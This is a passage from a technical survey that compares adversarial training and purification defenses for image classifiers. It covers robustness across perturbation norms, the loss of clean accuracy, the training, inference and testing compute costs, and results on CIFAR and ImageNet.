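The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, name the resulting poor transfer of robustness between norms as one of the two main limitations of adversarial training. They say that training against L-infinity attacks typically weakens a network against L2 attacks. A defense trained only on clean images has not been trained on any perturbation type, including L-infinity.

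This comparison is the most favorable to clean-only training. In the 2021 study by Bakiskan and colleagues, sparse coding kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than either PGD training or TRADES under L2 and L1 attacks, which used 40 PGD steps from each of 100 starting points. If an attacker can choose any of the study's L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets, accuracy is at most 19.98% for PGD training, 21.15% for TRADES and 37.33% for sparse coding, which is its L-infinity figure. The sparse-coding limit is probably the loosest of the three because that defense's gradients don't help PGD much in finding strong attacks.

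An adversarially trained network regains its advantage if its designers know which perturbations to expect. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Wu and colleagues list 84.97% as the best previous robust accuracy on RobustBench and report 86.06% for their own transformer, both under AutoAttack. DiffPure came close to older L2-trained networks, but its 77.65%, measured at the same budget with exact gradients, is well below the results of these two networks, which are larger and were also trained on synthetic images.

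Adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations gives some robustness to L2 perturbations. In Bakiskan and colleagues' test at a fixed L2 budget, a PGD-trained classifier kept 52.09% accuracy. Li, Tian and colleagues concluded that such training gives no L2 robustness on harder datasets. They ran the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks trained against L-infinity perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 it left 0.2% accuracy for their autoencoder and 0.0% for the adversarially trained classifier. But they describe no limit on the size of the perturbation, and without one the attack should reduce any classifier's accuracy to about zero, so these figures can't support their conclusion.

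Their MNIST result has the opposite problem. The same attack left accuracy at 82.7% and 93.0%, and failing on most images with no limit on perturbation size is a symptom of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had also reported, using PGD, that their MNIST network resisted large L2 perturbations, but Schott and colleagues later found it easy to fool under L2. PGD-trained networks on MNIST can evidently mask their gradients against L2 attacks, even though they are robust under the L-infinity budget used in training.

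Neither family of defenses defends against perturbations outside all of these budgets. The smooth changes that Kassis and colleagues used against DiffPure worked just as well when the classifier it protected was adversarially trained.

Designers can extend adversarial training to more perturbation types, most simply by varying the attack from batch to batch. Training on one type can then interfere with training on another because they share the same weights. Wang, Mo and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the network for each type, and optionally one for clean images. A further network keeps a slow running average of the copies' weights, and the copies periodically restart from it. The researchers report that the averaged network balances L-infinity and L2 robustness better than joint training does. Unlike a defense trained only on clean images, this method still requires designers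 to choose the perturbation types in advance.

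## The cost in clean accuracy

Purification and adversarial training both lower accuracy on clean images, but for different reasons. A purifier may discard detail the classifier needs, and its output may differ from the images the classifier was trained on. Adversarial training makes the network stop using features that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily change.

### Lost detail and unfamiliar images

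Suppose a classifier identifies one class by a small detail, such as a collar, that lies along a single direction in pixel space. The coordinate along that direction is 1/3 in the one image in ten that has a collar and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.01. A classifier trained on clean images might put its threshold halfway, at 1/6. With $\sigma=0.25$, the best linear denoiser multiplies deviations from the mean by 0.14, as in the earlier Gaussian example, so 1/3 becomes 0.075 and 0 becomes 0.029. Both are below the threshold, so the classifier misses every collar.

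A classifier retrained on denoised images could move its threshold to about 0.05 and get every image right, because the two values are still different. If a bottleneck left this direction out of the code, both values would become 0.033, and no classifier could tell them apart. In general, let $A$ be clean accuracy, $f$ the original classifier, $r$ the purifier and $f'$ a classifier retrained on purified images. The loss then splits into two parts:

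$$A(f)-A(f\circ r)=\big[A(f)-A(f'\circ r)\big]+\big[A(f'\circ r)-A(f\circ r)\big]$$

The left bracket is the accuracy lost because the autoencoder discards detail, and the right bracket is the accuracy lost because the classifier is unfamiliar with the reconstructed images. Retraining the classifier recovers the second loss, but it gives up one advantage of purification, which is that it works with an existing classifier.

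Training the classifier on an autoencoder's output makes those images familiar to it, but clean accuracy can still fall substantially. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the classifier in their sparse-coding defense this way, and its clean accuracy was 13 points below that of the undefended network. Li, Yin and colleagues also trained their classifier behind an autoencoder, but a much milder one, and clean accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than with the same adversarial training without it.

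The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the purifier's training data. Du and colleagues placed discrete diffusion purifiers trained on different datasets before a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 95.10% clean accuracy without purification. Averaged over 50 purifications, clean accuracy was 90.79% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 90.43% with one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. It was 82.75% with a purifier trained on a food dataset.

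Diffusion purifiers also begin by adding random noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would often hide a collar with a value of 1/3. But the defender still has the original image and can purify it again with fresh noise. Averaging 50 noisy copies reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.035, about a tenth of the difference between the two values.

Real systems average predictions instead of pixels, but the effect is similar. In Du and colleagues' main test, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.00% with one purification and 93.33% with predictions averaged over 50. Random variation therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the 6.1 points that a single purification loses relative to the undefended classifier. The remaining loss is nine images out of 510. Averaging raised the energy-based purifier's clean accuracy even more, from 72.16% to 85.69%, but left it more than nine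 points below the undefended classifier. Averaging also slightly lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy under the L-infinity attack.

### Features that predict well but are easy to change

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which adversarial training must lower clean accuracy, however much data is available. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

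$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.95\\-y&\text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{3}{\sqrt d}$$

With 3,072 weak features, the number of channel values in a CIFAR-10 image, $\eta$ is about 0.054. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 52% of the time. But the average of all of them has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which puts its mean three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training is likely to learn it.

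An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, here about 0.108, can shift every weak feature against the label. Their average then has mean $-\eta y$, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker can't flip the strong feature with this budget, because its values are $+1$ and $-1$, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard linear classifier and slightly larger $\eta$, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

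No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, an image whose strong feature is right has the same distribution as clean images of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked images correctly must therefore mislabel those clean images. Images whose strong feature is right make up 95% of the attacked images, while those whose strong feature is wrong make up only 5% of the clean ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

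Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in this example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because their definition requires the original label to remain the most probable one. In a typical attacked image, the strong feature favors the original class by 19 to 1, but the weak features favor the other class by about 66 million to 1. The other class is therefore more probable, but robust accuracy counts predicting it as an error.

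The example therefore applies to real images only if perturbations within the usual budgets can change the evidence this much. Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on real images are consistent with a trade-off but don't show what causes it. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, apparently by acting as extra data, but lowered it with the full datasets.

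### Are real classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real images don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the L-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. Perturbing two images toward each other by 8/255 each can reduce the distance between them by only about 0.063.

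If every possible image of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible image of another, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. One such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so its classification doesn't change. CIFAR-10's measured separation would give an $r$ of 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

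This proof requires a list of every possible image of each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a dataset doesn't guarantee separation in the distribution it was drawn from. The condition is easy to meet in a finite sample, because two unrelated photographs will almost always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values. The measurements by Yang and colleagues show that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not that a network could learn one that works on new images.

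A small human study suggests that the classes may be closer than those distances imply. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. By their criteria, 727 of these images no longer recognizably showed the labeled class. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, whether confidently or not.

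For about 7% of the test set, a perturbation of at most 8/255 seems to have changed what the picture shows, much as the attack does in Tsipras and colleagues' example. The figure is rough, because only three people labeled the images, all from the team that built the network, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognize even before an attack. But the result makes it doubtful that robust and clean accuracy can both reach 100% with perturbations of this size.

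Adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy mostly because what the network learns carries over less well to new images, not because the network becomes incapable of accurate classification. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of its clean training images but only 83.51% of the clean test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%.

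Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalization, improved both accuracies of a TRADES network, from 85.55% to 86.43% on clean images and from 46.63% to 49.01% under PGD attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of learning robust classifiers to generalization, and emphasizes the amount of training data. The large gains from synthetic images fit this explanation.

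### Losses on CIFAR-10

The table compares each defense with the undefended classifier from the same source. Accuracies are in percent and losses in percentage points.

| Defense | Source | Undefended | Defended | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Kim and colleagues | 89.67 | 88.32 | 1.35 |
| Sparse coding | Bakiskan and colleagues | 93.10 | 80.06 | 13.04 |
| DiffPure, one purification | Du and colleagues | 95.10 | 89.00 | 6.10 |
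| DiffPure, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 95.10 | 93.33 | 1.77 |
| Discrete diffusion, one purification | Du and colleagues | 95.10 | 85.69 | 9.41 |
| Discrete diffusion, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 95.10 | 92.94 | 2.16 |
| PGD training | Bakiskan and colleagues | 93.10 | 79.41 | 13.69 |
| PGD training | Yang and colleagues | 93.81 | 83.51 | 10.30 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | Yang and colleagues | 93.81 | 84.46 | 9.35 |
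| Adversarial training, 20 million synthetic images | RobustBench | 94.78 | 92.44 | 2.34 |
| Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | RobustBench | 94.78 | 93.68 | 1.10 |

The plain autoencoder lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but it gives almost no protection. Only one study tested both sparse coding, which trains only on clean images, and PGD adversarial training against a common baseline. Without extra data, the two methods lowered clean accuracy by nearly the same amount.

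DiffPure with 50 purifications and adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images reduce the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by similar amounts, and a sample of 510 images is too small to show which reduces it more. But the adversarially trained network is far more robust at L-infinity 8/255. DiffPure used to have a clear advantage in clean accuracy, but synthetic data has removed most of it.

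The small gap in clean accuracy in the last row comes from an unequal comparison. The leaderboard's standard model is a WideResNet-28-10 with no extra training data, while the leading robust model is a much larger WideResNet-94-16 that also trained on 300 million synthetic images. More data and a larger network can raise the accuracy of undefended classifiers too. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which is about six points above their own model's. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has higher clean accuracy (95.76%) than the standard model, but that comparison is unequal too. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require training the same network on the same images without attacks.

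Clean and robust accuracy still trade off among the robust models. Another adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, which used 10 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.69%, 1.25 points higher than the one in the table. Its robust accuracy is 63.89%, 3.42 points lower.

### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

Instead of asking one network to do both jobs, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one on each image and mix their predicted probabilities:

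$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le 1$$

Mixing the two networks' probabilities works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust network has weight $\alpha=0.6$ and the image shows a cat. On the clean image, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, while the standard network gives "cat" 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.30, so it classifies the image correctly. On another cat image, an attack makes the standard network give "dog" 1, but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The mixture is still correct, with 0.51 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog".

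If the robust network's correct class leads by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ under every allowed perturbation, the mixture stays correct whatever the standard network predicts. With $\alpha=0.6$, the required lead is about 0.67.

MixedNUTS widens the difference in confidence before mixing. It passes the robust network's scores through a function with three parameters that shrinks small leads and enlarges large ones, almost never changing the top class. A search then sets these parameters and $\alpha$ so that a chosen share of the robust network's correct answers under attack stay above the required lead, while as few as possible of its mistakes on clean images do. MixedNUTS always gives the standard network's top class a probability of 1, because an attack can make a standard network more confident in a wrong answer than it usually is in a right one.

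On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues measured robust accuracy with an adapted version of AutoAttack, because giving the top class a probability of exactly 1 removes the standard network's gradient. RobustBench lists a slightly higher robust accuracy, 70.08%, for ordinary AutoAttack. Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with most add-on defenses because the robustness comes from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

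The robust half is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. It is probably the leaderboard model that matches this description, which has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy by itself. If so, mixing gained about two points on clean images and lost about one under attack. On CIFAR-100, where robust networks make many more mistakes on clean images, Bai and colleagues report that mixing gained 7.86 points on clean images over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points under attack.

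Mixing the weights of two networks instead of their predictions produces a single network, which needs no more computation per image than an ordinary one. Wang, Mo and colleagues, who name the loss of clean accuracy as one of the two main limitations of adversarial training, apply their weight-averaging method to this problem. They train one copy of the network on clean images and another on L-infinity attacks, then average the weights.

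## The cost in computing

A defense uses computation when its designers train it, when its users run it on each image, and when testers attack it to check whether it works. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation during training but little during use or testing. This is roughly reversed for diffusion purifiers, which take much more computation to run and test than to train.

### How much an attack adds to training

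An ordinary training step runs the network forward on a batch of images to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient for the weights. PGD training first builds the attack, and each of the $K$ attack steps needs another forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that $K$-step PGD training takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

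This rule slightly overstates the arithmetic. At each layer, a backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input and another for its weights, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. An attack needs only the gradient for the input. If a forward pass counts as 1, an ordinary training step costs 3 and an attack step costs 2, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training if the attack code skips the weight gradients, and 8 times as much if it computes and discards them ($K+1$ for $K$ steps). Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training times fall in between. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a ratio of 6.9.

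Bartoldson and colleagues made the same kind of count for TRADES with ten attack steps, the method they used to train their leading network. The attack takes 20 units of computing, where one unit is a forward pass through the network. The clean prediction that the attack needs takes 1, and computing the loss and its gradient on both clean and attacked images takes 6. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary training step.

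### Free and Fast adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method, "free" adversarial training, uses each backward pass twice. A pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the image gradient for little extra work, so the method updates the weights and the perturbation together:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
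3. Update the weights, then move the perturbation by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, then use the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Free adversarial training makes $m$ times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total number of updates stays the same. With $m=8$, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. Under PGD with ten restarts, the network was 46.33% accurate, compared with 45.53% for seven-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the free method was less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' method with the same architecture. RobustBench lists 41.47% for the free method and 44.04% for theirs.

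In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to training with FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak. Their method starts from a random point within the budget of 8/255, takes a single step of 10/255, and clips the result to the budget. Each update needs two forward and two backward passes, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

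The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. All three methods used half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule designed for short training. The attack was PGD with 50 steps, ten restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one FGSM step) | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
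| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That holds against the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues originally reported for PGD training, but in this table PGD training's robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher. FGSM training takes less than a fifth of the time.

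The faster attack, FGSM, also accounts for only a small part of Wong and colleagues' best-known result, a network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. Mądry and colleagues' original code would have taken 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. When Wong and colleagues used seven-step PGD with the short schedule, half precision and a smaller network, they reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Those changes made training about 280 times faster, and replacing PGD with FGSM made it another 2.8 times faster.

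On ImageNet, fast training took 12.1 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 52.2 hours for free training. At a perturbation size of 2/255, both methods had about 43% robust accuracy, but fast training's clean accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower. Half precision alone would have cut free training's time to 38.8 hours. Free training is still used as a faster substitute for PGD training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

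### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can fail abruptly. When Wong and colleagues started each attack from the clean image instead of a random point, the network ended with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses, even on the training images, but clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse. Training with a random start and a step of 16/255 also failed this way. Stopping training when PGD accuracy started to collapse gave robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38% in these two cases.

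Wong and colleagues suspected that the failed versions trained on too narrow a set of perturbations, since nearly all of them changed each value by the full $\epsilon$. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this. A version of ten-step PGD training modified to test the idea was as robust as the standard version, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%. The paper argues instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average. FGSM treats the loss as linear in the image, which is more accurate over short distances.

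The step sizes fit this explanation. With a random start and a step of 10/255, about 37% of the values stop short of the limit, and the L2 size of the perturbation is typically about 89% of the maximum. With a step of 16/255, every value reaches the limit wherever it started, so the perturbation has the maximum L2 size, as it does when starting from the clean image. Both versions that failed used perturbations of this size.

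A random start doesn't remove the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that it fails at larger perturbation budgets. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through CIFAR-10 to the 70th. Wong and colleagues' 12-minute runs made about 30 passes, so they may have ended before a collapse could occur.

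*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several fixes. GradAlign keeps the loss gradients at the clean and attacked images similar, N-FGSM uses a stronger perturbation and doesn't clip it, and FGSM-MEP chooses starting points using information from earlier passes. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for testing whether newer methods avoid the problem, so anyone using a one-step method should check the network with a multi-step attack during training.

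### How far more computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues studied what larger training runs would achieve. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. If the synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, one of these formulas would be

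$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More weights reduce the left term and more images reduce the middle one, but nothing reduces $E$.

Adversarial training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, compared with the usual estimate of $6ND$ for a language model. The attack accounts for a factor of nine of the difference. The remaining factor of about 145 is roughly the number of positions in a CIFAR-10 image at which a WideResNet uses each weight.

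Under the formula, as computation increases, the network size $N$ and the number of training images $D$ should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as many images. By this standard, the previous leader on RobustBench was too large for its training run. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computation on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

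The formula also predicts that robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. They estimate that this would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The figure of $10^{30}$ operations is a very long extrapolation, about a billion times beyond anything tested. The best network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, took just over $10^{21}$. The prediction also applies only to this training method and family of networks. The predicted limit on accuracy is more credible than the estimate of the computing needed to reach it, because even people can no longer recognize the original class in some attacked images.

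### What a purifier costs to train

Training an autoencoder on clean images involves no attack, so each step takes the usual 3 units of computation. An autoencoder as large as the classifier, trained on the same images for as long, would add as much computation as one ordinary training run, but most are much smaller. Training the dictionary and decoder of the sparse-coding defense on CIFAR-10 took less than an hour and a half.

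Diffusion models are much larger than the autoencoders used for defense, and each has to learn to remove noise at many levels. But the designer of a purifier often doesn't have to train one. Nie and colleagues, for example, built DiffPure from existing models. The same purifier can also protect any classifier of similar images, whereas adversarial training has to start again for each new classifier.

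This advantage has shrunk because the best adversarially trained networks now depend on diffusion models too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leading network on 300 million synthetic images, each generated in 18 to 20 denoising steps, for a total of nearly 6 billion steps. That many steps would purify about 60 million images at 100 steps each. However, other designers can reuse the synthetic images, just as they can reuse a purifier.

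### The cost of each classified image

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its size, so it doesn't increase the computation needed to classify an image. In practice, however, the most robust networks are large and therefore take more computation to run. Designers can reduce this computation by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the number of weights requires only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

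An autoencoder adds one forward pass per image. The diffusion purifiers that Du and colleagues tested take 100 denoising steps, each running a large network once, so averaging predictions over 50 purifications takes 5,000 runs per image. The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Scoring a saved adversarial image with this purifier took 27 seconds, apparently for a full set of 50 purifications. That delay would be acceptable for a few medical scans but not for video.

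Using fewer, larger denoising steps reduces the computation proportionally. At the extreme, a diffusion model that removes all the noise in one step acts as a denoising autoencoder, whose best output is a blurry average of the possible clean images.

Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy with one purification at 89.00% in their own test and 80.00% in Lee and Kim's test, which uses a shortened denoising process. They attribute the lower figure to the shortened process. A purifier trained specifically to work in a few steps might lose less accuracy, but it would need its own adaptive evaluation, because DiffPure's robust accuracy doesn't apply to it.

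### An illustrative break-even point

Whether adversarial training or purification uses less computation overall depends on how many images the system will classify. Suppose a classifier needs 4 billion operations for a forward pass, and ordinary training makes 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At three times the cost of a forward pass per image, training takes

$$3\times 4\times10^{9}\times 1.28\times10^{6}\times 90\approx 1.4\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

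By the $K+1$ rule, three-step adversarial training adds three times that amount, or about $4.1\times10^{18}$ operations. Suppose also that a diffusion purifier runs a network 100 times per image, at $1.1\times10^{12}$ operations per run, for a total of $1.1\times10^{14}$ operations per image. These sizes are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of a particular system.

The table shows how many images each purifier can process before it has used more computation than adversarial training added. The right column applies if the attack computes only image gradients, which reduces the added training computation to $2.8\times10^{18}$.

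| Purifier | Added operations per image | Break-even, $K+1$ rule | Break-even, image gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 100 calls, 50 purifications | $5.5\times10^{15}$ | 750 | 500 |
| Diffusion, 100 calls | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | 38,000 | 25,000 |
| Diffusion, one call | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 3.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Autoencoder as large as the classifier | $4\times10^{9}$ | 1.0 billion | 0.7 billion |

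With 100 calls per image, the diffusion purifier would use more computation on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set than adversarial training added in total. The autoencoder could process about a billion images before it used that much. Saving computation is therefore a reasonable argument for an autoencoder, but not for a diffusion purifier in a busy system.

The example leaves out the computation needed to train the purifiers. Including it would lower all these numbers, while sharing a purifier can raise them. If ten classifiers label the same images, each image needs to be purified only once, but the extra computation for adversarial training is repeated for each classifier. The break-even point for the 100-call purifier would then be about 380,000 images. The example also compares only computation, and the defenses in the table differ greatly in robustness.

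### The cost of testing

An attack on an ordinary network with 100 PGD steps takes about 200 forward passes per image. Testers can easily run this many, and Bartoldson and colleagues ran the stronger AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

For DiffPure, each of the 100 PGD steps averages gradients over 20 purifications, and each purification has 100 denoising steps. With checkpointing, every denoising step costs about three forward passes: one to purify, one to recompute the step, and one for the gradient. The total is

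$$100\times20\times100\times3=600{,}000$$

forward passes of the diffusion network for a single image. Du and colleagues' exact attack took 18 minutes per image. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 125 days on the same hardware. They used 510 images, and each DiffPure experiment still took nine days.

A slower attack isn't necessarily stronger. When Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications, the adjoint attack from the original DiffPure evaluation took 23 minutes per image and left accuracy at 91.67% in a small sample. On the same hardware, Lee and Kim's attack took four minutes and was far more effective, though less effective than the exact attack.

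Testing few images makes the results imprecise. If a defense classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives this margin for a robust accuracy of 40%.

| Test images | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.4 |
| 100 | ±9.6 |
| 510 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Du and colleagues used 60 images for their repeated trials and 100 for ImageNet. With 100 images, a defense measured at 40% could plausibly have a true robust accuracy anywhere from 30% to 50%. Many papers claim improvements much smaller than this uncertainty.

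Averaging over many purifications of each image reduces the extra error from a defense's randomness, but not the error from the choice of images. A result from 60 images can therefore look stable across repeated runs and still be 12 percentage points off.

Testers can reduce both errors without running more attacks. They can compare defenses or attacks on the same images, so that the choice of images affects both results similarly. Suppose two attacks on the same 510 images disagree on 60, with the first attack alone succeeding on 50 and the second alone on 10. Their success rates differ by 7.8 points, with a margin of error of about three points, whereas two separate samples would give a margin of about six. Testers can also save the adversarial images and purify them again for scoring, which took 27 seconds per image for the energy-based purifier, compared with 13 minutes for a standard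 evaluation.

None of these margins includes the error from using a weak attack. Testers with limited computation may be tempted to use fewer attack steps or average fewer gradients, and testing on more images won't correct the error this causes.

The amount of computation needed for testing also affects which defenses get tested. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used the full ImageNet validation set for most of their tests of image-compression models as purifiers, but left out diffusion-based ones as "prohibitively expensive to evaluate at scale". The computation is much less of an obstacle to an attacker, who may need only one adversarial image and can make it in 18 minutes.

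## Evidence from ImageNet and larger images

Saying that a defense "scales" can mean that it works at higher resolution, with more classes, with more training data or with larger models. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet usually changes all four at once. A standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten and 1.28 million training images instead of 50,000, and designers normally choose a larger network for it. The sparse-coding defense did well on Imagenette, which has larger images than CIFAR-10 but no more classes and fewer training images, so it tests scaling only in resolution.

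CIFAR-100 comes closest to isolating the effect of more classes, because it has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on RobustBench at L-infinity 8/255, and found 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% on CIFAR-100. Purifiers lose at least as much accuracy. The best clean-only purifier tested in *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fell from 50.57% to 24.39%. With more classes, an attacker has more wrong answers to choose from, and some are close to the right one. Each class also has only a tenth as many training images, which may explain part of the drop.

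### Adversarial training with larger networks and more data

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported that an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer reached 74.36% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 38.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The model was trained for only ten epochs to save time.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, looked for a better way to do adversarial training. They started from networks already trained on clean images and used heavy data augmentation. For the largest comparisons, they trained for 250 to 300 passes over the data against a two-step attack. They also changed the first stage of the network, where ConvNeXts and vision transformers normally reduce the image's resolution sharply in a single layer. They spread this reduction over several convolutional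 layers, called a ConvStem. The table shows accuracy in percent for two small networks, with fixed budgets for each kind of perturbation.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-S | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

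The networks were trained only on L-infinity perturbations, but the ConvStem helped most against L2 and L1 perturbations. Architecture is therefore partly responsible for poor protection against perturbations not used in training, and designers can improve this protection without training on more kinds of attack.

Singh and colleagues also tested resolution separately by enlarging the test images beyond the training size. Robust accuracy rose, with diminishing returns at very high resolutions. They found this surprising, since a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. One possible reason is that enlarging a photograph increases the L2 norms of its content and of the largest allowed perturbation by about the same factor, so the perturbation grows little relative to the image.

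Larger networks have raised robust accuracy further. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in percent.

| Adversarially trained network | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 2022 | 74.36 | 38.61 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 2023 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 2023 | 77.00 | 57.70 |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| ViT-g, trained with AdvXL | 2024 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

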